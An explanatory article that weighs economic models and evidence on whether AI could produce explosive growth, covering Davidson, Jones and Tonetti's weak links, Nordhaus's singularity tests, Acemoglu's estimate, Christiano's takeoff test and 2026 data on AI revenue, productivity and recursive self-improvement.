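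GATE's main decision-maker is an imaginary planner who invests to maximize people's consumption over time and, by default, knows in advance how well AI will work. Real investors don't know this, which may make them invest less, and an optional setting accounts for their uncertainty. The model also leaves out the supply of training data, new tasks that might appear, and technological progress outside AI. It is therefore most useful for showing which assumptions would lead to explosive growth by a given date. The growth rates it produces are no more reliable than its assumption about how much computing it takes to automate each task.

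### What odds the authors give

The published probabilities refer to different events, so the conditions matter as much as the numbers.

| Source | Event | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | World output grows by over 30% a year by 2100 | over 10% | none |
| Davidson | The same | over one third | sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Widespread automation, then explosive growth, by 2100 | about even | none |
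| Forethought | AI progress keeps accelerating through one loop alone | 50%, 65% or 80%, depending on the loop | AI research is already automated |

Davidson multiplies a chance of over 30% that the AI arrives in time by a chance of over one third that growth then explodes, which gives an overall chance of over 10%. These are all minimums, so 10% isn't his central estimate. He puts the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than half, because there would be enormous incentives to remove it and one country removing it could be enough. He also gives at least a 25% chance to a future in which, by 2100, the world economy takes about 50 years to double.

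Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds of explosive growth, which allows for the chance that AI never automates most work. Unless they consider this automation certain, they must think explosive growth is more likely than not if AI does automate most work. They reviewed nine counterarguments, including regulation and scarce inputs, and found none decisive. But they warn against putting much confidence in their estimate, because it applies economic models far outside tested conditions.

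Economists who weren't asked about AI forecast much slower growth. In the survey that Davidson discusses, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100, and the mean forecast was 2.1%. The organisers showed them growth rates for the twentieth century only. Their answers are good evidence of how fast economists expected incomes to grow in ordinary conditions, but weak evidence of how fast they would expect incomes to grow if machines could replace workers.

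### What transformative AI means

Karnofsky popularised the term "transformative AI", which he defined, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition sets a minimum size for the change but doesn't specify its form. Living standards alone would be a poor measure, for example, because income per head rose very little in the thousands of years after people began to farm.

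Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, used a definition of transformative AI that is easier to measure. In a draft report that Davidson cites, she defined it as AI that raises growth in world output to about 20–30% a year, seven to ten times today's 3%. She put the chance of this at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. The industrial revolution eventually increased growth by a larger factor, but over well more than a century.

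The two definitions can give different answers. An AI that changed warfare and government but left growth at 3% might meet Karnofsky's definition but would not meet Cotra's. Both definitions use history only to indicate how large the change must be, without assuming that a third revolution is due.

### How much the case depends on the past

The argument from machine labour rests on different evidence from the argument that growth will speed up because it has done so before. People often present the two together because both are arguments for explosive growth.

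Another acceleration can be projected from past growth without assuming anything about AI. When Davidson used Roodman's model to estimate the first year of 30% growth, the median was 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. In his 2001 paper, Hanson cites his own projection from past growth modes that the economy would shift to doubling every one or two years around 2025. At its actual growth rate in 2025, the world economy would take about 20 years to double. Hanson discusses AI as a possible cause in IEEE Spectrum, where he argues that such a large speed-up would need a remarkable new tool and that human-level machine intelligence would be enough.

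The mechanism doesn't depend on data from before the twentieth century. The estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find comes from data on American research since the 1930s, and the exponent on capital comes from modern economies. Evidence that farming never raised the growth rate would therefore not affect the condition c + λ/β > 1.

Because extra output no longer produces extra people, Davidson thinks nobody should trust the long-run models for the future unless AI can replace human workers. If it can, he thinks AI would bring back the conditions that existed for most of history, and the present era of steady growth would be the exception.

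Still, Karnofsky concedes on Cold Takes that the overall case would be somewhat weaker without the historical pattern. It would lose Kremer's comparison of isolated societies, which supports the claim that more minds produce faster progress. It would also lose the extrapolated dates, and the machine-labour argument can't replace them because it doesn't predict when the AI will arrive.

In reply to people who call 30% growth unprecedented, Davidson points out that growth of 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% around 1900 was also unprecedented. This reply depends only on growth having broken records before, so it would hold whether growth rose along a smooth curve, in a series of steps or in a single jump.

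Giving up the pattern of past accelerations would lower Davidson's estimate only modestly. If it reduced the chance of explosive growth, given AI able to replace human workers, from a third to a quarter, his overall figure would fall from 10% to 7.5%. Progress in AI could change the figure much more. If such AI were certain to arrive in time, and the chance of explosive growth given that AI stayed at a third, the overall figure would rise from 10% to 33%.

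## The case that AI would leave growth near its usual rate

Economists can think AI is powerful and still expect growth to stay near its usual rate, since much of the dispute is about timing. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it could well speed up growth, but he expects the tasks that still need people to slow any acceleration. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes his article as a strong reason to expect little change in total growth for ten or twenty years.

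### Electricity and computers as precedents

American output per head has kept growing at about 1.7% a year as electricity spread to nearly every home and factory, and computers to nearly every office. Both changed daily life greatly, but neither permanently changed the growth rate. Economists call them general-purpose technologies because almost every industry can use them. If AI is like these technologies rather than like farming, the obvious forecast is that growth will continue at its usual rate.

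General-purpose technologies also spread slowly. The standard example is the electric motor in American factories, which the economic historian Paul David used in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power to the machines. Owners placed machines according to how much power each needed, often on several floors to keep the shafts short. When electric motors became available, many owners put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but did not change how the work was done.

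The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and use cheaper single-storey buildings. But that often meant building a new factory, which few owners wanted to do while the old one still made money. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about a twentieth of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s.

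The delay spreads the gain over many years, so it adds less to growth in any one year. A technology that eventually raises output by half adds about 1 percentage point to annual growth if it takes forty years to spread, and about 4 points if it takes ten.

Steady growth has another explanation, though. Since ideas get harder to find, growth might have faded without electricity and computers. Steady growth would then mean that new technologies had arrived just fast enough to offset the decline, and a more powerful one could raise growth. In the working-paper version of his article, Jones accepts that AI may be only the latest general-purpose technology, but says that automating intelligence itself could have broader effects. Unlike an electric motor, AI might be able to design a better version of itself. The precedent is therefore a good guide to AI only if people use it as a tool, rather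 than being replaced by it in research.

### What free tasks are worth

Some tasks will probably take longer to automate than others. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the examples of helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. The paper calls such tasks "weak links", because production needs all of them and the scarcest one limits total output.

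The CES form shows how strong this limit is. Divide the economy's tasks into two groups, and let s be the share of costs that goes to the first group today. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is one half, and every quantity is 1 to begin with, then

1 / output = s / (amount of the first group) + (1 − s) / (amount of the second group)

Now suppose that machines make the first group of tasks free, so that people can have as much of them as they like. The first term on the right disappears, and output becomes 1 / (1 − s). If the free tasks made up half of costs, output doubles. If they made up 90%, it rises tenfold. For other values of σ below 1,

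output = [1 / (1 − s)]^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use the first two rows. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would make the country only 1% or 2% richer. They estimate that cognitive work, meaning work that could be done remotely at a computer, makes up about a third of output. At their preferred σ of 0.3, making all of it free would raise output by less than a fifth.

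People on both sides cite this kind of result because it gives the size of the gain but not its timing. A tenfold rise in output spread over 50 years would add 4.7% a year, which is very fast but well short of explosive growth. Spread over ten years, it would add 26% a year, which is close to the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth even before counting other growth.

Automating tasks at a steady pace doesn't produce steady growth either. Suppose σ is one half and machines make a further 1% of tasks free every year, measured by today's costs. Output grows by 1% in the first year, 2% when the free share rises from 50% to 51%, 11% when it rises from 90% to 91%, and 25% when it rises from 95% to 96%. Erdil and Besiroglu count slow automation among the more compelling objections to explosive growth. But they point out that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so if full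 automation is possible, it is hard to describe a path to it without explosive growth near the end.

The formula also leaves out what the workers and equipment that used to do the free tasks could produce elsewhere, because Jones and Tonetti hold the output of all other tasks fixed. If tasks making up half of costs became free and all their workers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks, those tasks would have twice as many inputs, and output would rise fourfold instead of doubling. In the 90% case, the remaining tasks would have ten times as many inputs, and output would rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Only some of this could happen, since accountants can retrain as nurses but some inputs, such as office blocks, can't be moved to the remaining tasks. The table is therefore a fair guide to the first few years but probably too low for the long run.

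### Weak links in the American record

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation has already happened. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in several American industries and in the private economy as a whole, and estimate what fraction machines did in different years. By its estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Growth did not accelerate in that time, and capital owners' share of income rose only from 35% to 42%.

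This is the best evidence that an economy can automate a great deal without growing faster. In their account, a firm gains almost nothing when it first replaces a worker with a machine, because it switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, but the existing machines had kept improving, the private economy's productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

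These figures depend heavily on the chatbot's estimates. If the true pace of automation was half the estimate, the lower bound on machines' advantage in the private economy falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The 87% also falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3.

In their projections, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research, which in turn speeds up automation. They test two rates of machine improvement. In the cautious version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the private economy as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been at constant growth. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches almost 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

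The cautious version is less reassuring in the long run than its first fifty years suggest. When the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth in income per person eventually settles at

Φ × (population growth) / (1 − Φ)

where Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti put Φ at 0.95 in the cautious version and population growth at 1% a year, which gives 19% a year. Growth takes centuries to get there, but it does not stay near 2%. The formula is also very sensitive. With Φ at 0.9 the rate would be 9%, and with Φ above 1 growth explodes, as it does in the fast version.

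Long-run growth also depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the cautious version of the model, the different paths look the same for 75 years, so no one alive today could tell from growth figures which path the economy was on.

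In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and people in the AI industry largely to views about weak links. He uses the paper as an example, quoting an earlier set of its results in which output is 4% higher by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for, and so expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in the version discussed there.

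The fast version copies the history of one industry and uses no measurements of AI, so it is not an upper limit. But it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual trend, so the economy was behind that path from the beginning.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus tried to find out whether an explosion in growth had already begun. He defines a singularity as growth of more than 20% a year. He argues that rapid progress in computing matters for the whole economy only if information can easily replace other things, either in what people buy or in how firms produce. Otherwise, goods and inputs that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending, and progress in computing eventually stops mattering.

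In one of his simulations, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is 1.25. Capital gradually takes over production, and after about 70 years growth is too fast to fit on his chart. He derived one test about consumers and six about production from models like this, and applied them to American data.

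| If a singularity were approaching | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers would spend a rising share on goods that get cheaper fast | A slight shift the other way, which cost at most 0.1 points of growth a year | Negative |
| Productivity growth would rise | An average of 1.3% a year since 1949, with a slight decline | Negative |
| Capital would earn a rising share of income | A rise of almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive |
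| Capital goods would get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | A fall of 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, but 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital would grow much faster than output | Capital grew more slowly than output | Negative |
| Information capital would be a rising share of all capital | Software rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012, but computers fell from 0.7% to 0.5% | Positive |
| Wages would grow faster | Growth of 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | Negative |

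The two positive results also suggest that a singularity is far off. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital earns about 80% of income. At the pace since 2000, capital would not reach that share until about 2100. Information capital would take more than another century to dominate. Nordhaus (2021), the journal version of the paper, still concluded that the singularity was not near.

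One objection is that official statistics miss the benefits of free online services. Nordhaus estimates that these were worth about $135 billion to Americans in 2015, which would add 0.04 percentage points a year to growth over the previous two decades. His inputs (half an hour of personal use a day, worth $9 an hour, for 245 million adults) give about $400 billion, but that would still add only about 0.1 points a year, far too little to hide an explosion in growth.

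A more serious problem is that the tests are designed to detect a gradual build-up, so they would give no warning if machines suddenly became able to replace most workers. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, one participant complains that the paper applies an opinionated model to a small amount of short-term data. Hanson titled his post about the paper *Failed Singularity Model* because four of the six predictions about production had the wrong sign. Those failures count against Nordhaus's model, but other models of explosive growth make different predictions.

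Growth might even explode without meeting two of the tests. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth can explode while capital's share of income stays near 37%, so the share doesn't have to rise. And if machine workers are cheap, each dollar of capital produces more output than before, so capital would fall relative to output, not rise.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests monthly. It drops the comparison of capital with output, because that ratio could move either way, and adds indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation. In the 1 July 2026 update, six of the twelve indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

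The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both have continued long upward trends. The lab compares each indicator with its trend value for 2010, so a series that was already rising can count as strong evidence even if its trend has not changed recently. Output growth and both measures of productivity growth were neutral.

### Acemoglu's estimate

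Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, estimated AI's effect from the tasks it can do. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. It says that when some tasks get cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by

(share of output that those tasks account for) × (average saving on their cost)

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains that Acemoglu uses one study's estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks, and another's that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of output. If AI cut the cost of those tasks by 15%, for example, productivity would rise by 0.7% in total, or 0.07% a year over a decade. Acemoglu's own estimate is about this size, and Jones and Tonetti report it as less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

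Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, repeats the calculation for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. He estimates that 40% of output is exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's figure, although both use the same ratings of tasks. Most of the difference comes from tasks of which AI could do between 50% and 90%. Arnon includes them, whereas Acemoglu read the rating as exactly 50% and left them out.

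Arnon keeps the 23%, so AI affects just under 10% of output at first, rising to about 15% over two decades. He expects the saving on labour costs to rise from 25% to 40%. If labour makes up about 60% of the cost of these tasks, the eventual gain is 15% × 40% × 60%, or 3.6%, close to the 3.7% he projects for 2075. AI's boost to yearly growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s and then fades, because firms run out of profitable tasks to automate.

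Other estimates are higher than Acemoglu's. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices in 2024 and arrived at 0.7 points a year. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 2023 forecasts of 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 points from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. The highest is about forty times Acemoglu's, but even an extra 2.8 points would leave world growth below 6%.

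The low results come mainly from the formula's inputs. If AI made all of Arnon's exposed tasks free, the same formula would give a gain of about 40%, or 3.4% a year if the gain arrived within a decade. The 23% figure is especially doubtful because it comes from a study of computer vision, such as checking products by camera, and is weak evidence about systems that write text or code. The estimates of savings come mostly from trials in which early AI tools helped people with their work but didn't replace them.

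*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects more broadly that Acemoglu sets aside the most important ways AI could affect the economy, yet still claims to cover its whole effect. Arnon openly leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation. Without that effect, output doesn't feed back into ideas, so the method could not produce an acceleration whatever numbers went into it. These estimates are useful forecasts of what a given generation of AI tools will do over about a decade, but they can't test the claim that better AI would speed up research.

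### How fast people adopt AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption, not invention, will determine how fast AI changes the economy. A laboratory can release a better model every few months, but companies then have to turn it into products, and customers have to learn to trust those products and reorganise their work around them. These later steps depend on people, organisations and laws, which change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital, for example, can't let a program prescribe drugs just because it did well in an exam. On this view, AI could transform the economy as thoroughly as electricity did, but take decades to do it.

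Arnon's comparison with earlier technologies partly supports them. At the end of their first decade, personal computers, the internet and cloud computing were each used on the job by 40% to 50% of workers, and adoption then slowed sharply. Generative AI has spread somewhat faster, reaching 26% of American workers within two years of ChatGPT's release. But the share of workers who use a tool is a poor measure of how far firms have reorganised around it, just as a count of electrified factories would have included those that had only replaced a steam engine with one electric motor.

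The usual reply is that an AI able to do a whole job would require less reorganisation than a tool does. A firm could take it on like a remote employee, using the same messages, documents and deadlines. The AI could also help redesign the work, and new firms could build themselves around AI without waiting for old ones to change. This is plausible for work that people already do entirely on computers, but less convincing for hospitals, building sites and government offices, where much of the delay comes from needing other people's consent and physical equipment.

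### Energy, experiments and regulation

Physical limits would also slow explosive growth, although energy is a weaker limit than it first appears. At 30% growth a year, output would rise almost fourteenfold in a decade. For energy use not to rise, the energy needed for each unit of output would have to fall by 23% a year. Nordhaus notes that computing has seen such improvements. A desktop computer needs about ten trillion times less power for each calculation than the 1940s computer ENIAC did. He concludes that, in theory, the use of materials and energy could fall as fast as production rises.

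Reducing the energy used per unit of output is much easier for computing than for steel, cement or freight, which need a certain minimum of energy per tonne. But the Earth receives thousands of times as much energy from sunlight as people use. Even without any gain in efficiency, energy use could grow by 30% a year for about thirty years before it reached that limit. Until then, the harder problem is building mines, power stations and transmission lines quickly enough. Energy and materials could therefore delay or end a growth explosion, but they don't rule out several decades of very fast growth.

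Experiments are harder to speed up, because some consist mostly of waiting. A trial of a drug for a slow disease has to follow patients for years, however clever its designers. Suppose a project takes seven years of thinking and three of waiting for results. If AI cut the thinking time to zero, the project would still take three years, a little over three times as fast as before. AI could run more trials at once, choose better ones and replace some with simulations. Waiting is also much less of a limit in mathematics and software, where tests take seconds, which is one reason many forecasts of an explosion start with AI research. But fast progress in software can't remove the delays in medicine or construction.

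Governments could also slow AI down, either deliberately or through existing rules such as medical licensing and building permits. Davidson argues that a single country without such rules could be enough for explosive growth, but this would take time. A country that produces 1% of world output and grows by 30% a year adds only 0.3 percentage points to world growth at first. If the rest of the world grows by 3% a year, that country needs about twenty years to match everyone else's combined output. It would also have to import machines and materials from countries that might refuse to sell them. Regulation in the largest economies could therefore delay explosive growth by decades, but nearly every country would have to keep its restrictions to prevent it permanently.

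### Where the two camps part

People who expect ordinary growth assume that some essential work will need people for many decades, while those who expect an explosion assume that machines will eventually do all of it, or so nearly all that the rest no longer matters. A less basic disagreement is over how much the remaining tasks would limit output. If the tasks that make up 90% of costs became free, output would rise less than threefold with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, but a thousandfold with σ at 0.75.

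Another disagreement is about what AI will do. Acemoglu and Arnon treat it as a way to lower the cost of existing work. Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu treat it as a new supply of workers, including researchers, that people can expand by spending more. Jones and Tonetti also model automated research, so they disagree with the optimists mainly about speed. In their model, income becomes infinite before 2060 if machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have.

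## How a new acceleration would begin, and what measurements to 2026 show

If AI speeds up growth, there will be a first year in which the figures look unusual. The three readings of history imply different things about that year and how much time would pass between the first signs and explosive growth.

Under a power law, they would have decades. If the scale effect (B) is 0.55 and growth starts at the 3.1% that the IMF forecasts for 2026, world output would take about 19 years to double, and growth would still be only about 4.5% a year by then.

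On the step reading, they might have a few years. Hanson simulated a fourth growth mode that doubles output every 2.3 weeks and complements the existing economy as strongly as industry complemented farming. He arbitrarily chose 2041 as the year it starts to matter. The new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous level in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, which would turn 4% growth into 4.24%. That increase would be statistically indistinguishable from an ordinary good year. In the simulation, the economy grows by a larger factor in the six years to 2047 than in the two million years before them.

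If farming and industry each had their own causes, past accelerations do not show how a new one would begin. In Hansen and Prescott's model, for instance, a new production method has no effect on output until it becomes profitable. Anyone looking for early signs of an acceleration would then have to study AI itself.

### Christiano's doubling test

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano proposed a way to tell a gradual onset from an abrupt one. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, so "slow" is relative. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks people will already be using weaker AI that makes growth very fast before anyone builds AI that can double output in a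 year.

A smooth power law passes the test whenever B is 2 or less. On such a curve, each doubling reduces the time left until the singularity to 2^(−B) of what it was. If B is 1, output doubles between eight and four years before the singularity, and the first one-year doubling begins two years before it. Nearly all estimates of B for world output and population are between 0.4 and 1.3, so on the continuous reading a four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling.

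In Hanson's simulated transition, output would not double in the four years before the first one-year doubling began. With his parameters, it would grow by only about 55% in that time. The one-year doubling would begin about three years after the change in growth first became noticeable.

For AI, the result of the test depends on how fast AI output grows. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* questions whether AI progress would show up in gross domestic product (GDP, one country's output) well before AI became superintelligent. A reply to the post gives an example in which AI can replace people completely, so total output is AI output plus human output. Suppose AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI output grew from about 1% of human output to match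 it, so total output had already doubled once, allowing for a little growth in human output. If AI output quadrupled every year, total output would rise by only about two thirds in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the test for a "slow" takeoff would fail. The line between a "slow" and a "fast" takeoff is therefore close to a threefold yearly increase in AI output.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for past cases that would have failed. The researchers took estimates of GWP, mostly DeLong's, and checked at each date whether the economy had doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled in four times as many. They found two cases:

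- Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BCE, and had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- It doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BCE, probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000. At the pace of the preceding 15,000 years, a doubling would have taken about 45,000.

The centuries after 1300 come close. Output doubled in 300 years, and it had not doubled in the 1,200 years just before. It had, however, doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. AI Impacts treats this as a different kind of case because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300.

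The industrial revolution is not on the list because, in these data, growth sped up gradually enough to pass, although it rose further than at any time since farming began. Both failures come from the period when population estimates are least reliable, and radiocarbon dates suggest much steadier growth. The search therefore gives some reason to expect a gradual onset, but only one well-documented transition supports it.

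### How a small sector lifts the total

A sector that makes up a tenth of the economy and doubles every two years grows at a rate of about 35% a year and adds 3.5 percentage points to total growth. If it doubles every year, it adds about 7 points. These are the rates at the moment when its share is a tenth, and its contributions over the following year would be larger because its share would rise. A sector that makes up a thousandth of the economy adds less than a tenth of a point at either speed, which is too little to notice.

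OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, scaled up to a full year, is still about 0.11% of world output. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) reported OpenAI's figure for late September, and Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) reported Anthropic's for the end of July. The two figures total about $135 billion. World output in 2026 is about $128 trillion at market exchange rates, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses IMF data.

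To reach 10% of the world economy, revenue would have to grow about 95-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, with Anthropic's growing faster. At that pace, the 95-fold increase would take a little over four years, ending in late 2030 or early 2031. For simplicity, the table holds the size of the world economy fixed.

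| Autumn of | Revenue | Share of world output | Increase over the year, in points of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.14 trillion | 0.1% | 0.07 |
| 2027 | $0.4 trillion | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 0.9% | 0.6 |
| 2029 | $3.6 trillion | 2.8% | 1.9 |
| 2030 | $10.9 trillion | 8.5% | 5.7 |

On this path, AI would have no visible effect on world growth until about 2028, but by 2030 it would more than double the growth rate. If revenue only doubled each year, it would reach 10% of world output in 2033, or in about 2039 if it doubled every two years.

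None of these dates should be treated as a forecast. Both revenue figures rest on unnamed sources, and they leave out Google and every other developer. More importantly, a developer's contribution to output is its value added, which is its revenue minus what it buys from other firms, above all rented computing. If a law firm pays for AI, the payment is part of the cost of its legal services, and GDP counts it only once. Some customers also pay for AI with money that used to go to translators or older software, so not all of the revenue is extra output.

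Revenue can also understate what AI is worth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites experiments in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would accept to give up chatbots. The answers imply benefits to users well above what the companies earn. But GDP leaves out most of these benefits, so they would not make the acceleration show up in GDP any sooner.

The largest doubt is whether AI revenue can keep tripling. Hanson's point that nearly all fast processes slow down as the economy limits them applies here. At 10% of world output, AI revenue would be about two fifths the size of the American economy. Customers would pay that much only if AI were doing a large part of the world's work.

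### Growth, productivity and adoption in 2026

World growth has not accelerated. World output grew by 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. The October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), as reported in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), puts growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. For the United States, where the largest AI companies are, it forecasts 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027.

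AI may still be raising growth, but other events in 2026 could be hiding the effect. War in the Middle East disrupted energy shipments, and the IMF expects oil prices to average nearly 41% more than in 2025. Its economists think the AI boom is offsetting much of the damage. According to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026), IMF head Kristalina Georgieva called investment in AI infrastructure a key factor in keeping growth near 3%.

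But this effect comes from building AI, not from using it. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if its computers never make anyone more productive. The gains also go to few countries. The United States and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment, and 32 countries now produce 95% of world growth, compared with 54 in the IMF's April report. Faster growth in 2027 wouldn't be evidence of an AI takeoff either, since the forecast assumes that energy shipments recover and that the boom in AI demand cools.

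Productivity is a better measure of the effects of using AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that American output per hour rose by that amount in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The later period includes three years before ChatGPT existed, and the earlier one includes the financial crisis, so AI can't explain the whole difference. Even if it did, an increase of 0.7 percentage points is within the range that economists forecast for an ordinary general-purpose technology.

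Labour's share of output in the same data fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is consistent with machines taking over work, but the share was already falling long before AI could write coherent text.

AI adoption is rising steadily rather than explosively. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, it would take almost five more years for half of firms to report using AI. But the share of firms using AI, like the share of workers using it, is a weak guide to how much work AI does.

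In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

AI has advanced furthest in programming, but even there the gains shrink before they reach the customer. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

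Weak links would produce this pattern. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, a 180% rise in coding raises releases by 30% if coding accounts for about 36% of the cost of a release. Even unlimited coding would raise releases by only 56%, until AI took over more of the testing, design and decisions about what to build. The lack of a rise in downloads is a separate problem, because people have only so much use for new software.

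### Whether AI research is feeding on itself

The economy could look normal while research inside AI companies was already speeding up. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation group METR, and eight co-authors try to measure this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether an improvement in AI helps researchers enough to produce another at least as large.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They measure progress in software by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to reach the same ability. The calculation has three steps:

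- A 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.
- Each extra point makes research more productive by some percentage, which nobody has measured directly.
- A 1% increase in research effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency. The basis for this is that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

For a 1% gain to reproduce itself, 0.065 points must therefore add 1% to research effort, so each point must add about 15%.

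To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and his co-authors compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with the newer Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. To reach it, researchers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

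The fourfold figure is probably too high, because staff were judging their own productivity. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. People also do only part of the work of research, and much of the rest is running experiments on scarce chips.

The result also depends on the assumption that efficiency triples each year, but the paper lists another estimate of tenfold. If the tenfold estimate were right and research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point. A true value of 9% would exceed that and reverse the result. The finding that AI research is not yet feeding on itself is therefore the best guess from poor data, and the paper presents it as a rough calculation.

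They also think the feedback is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and a 2026 model beat them 64% of the time. Both results are consistent with stronger feedback, but neither can be converted into a percentage per index point.

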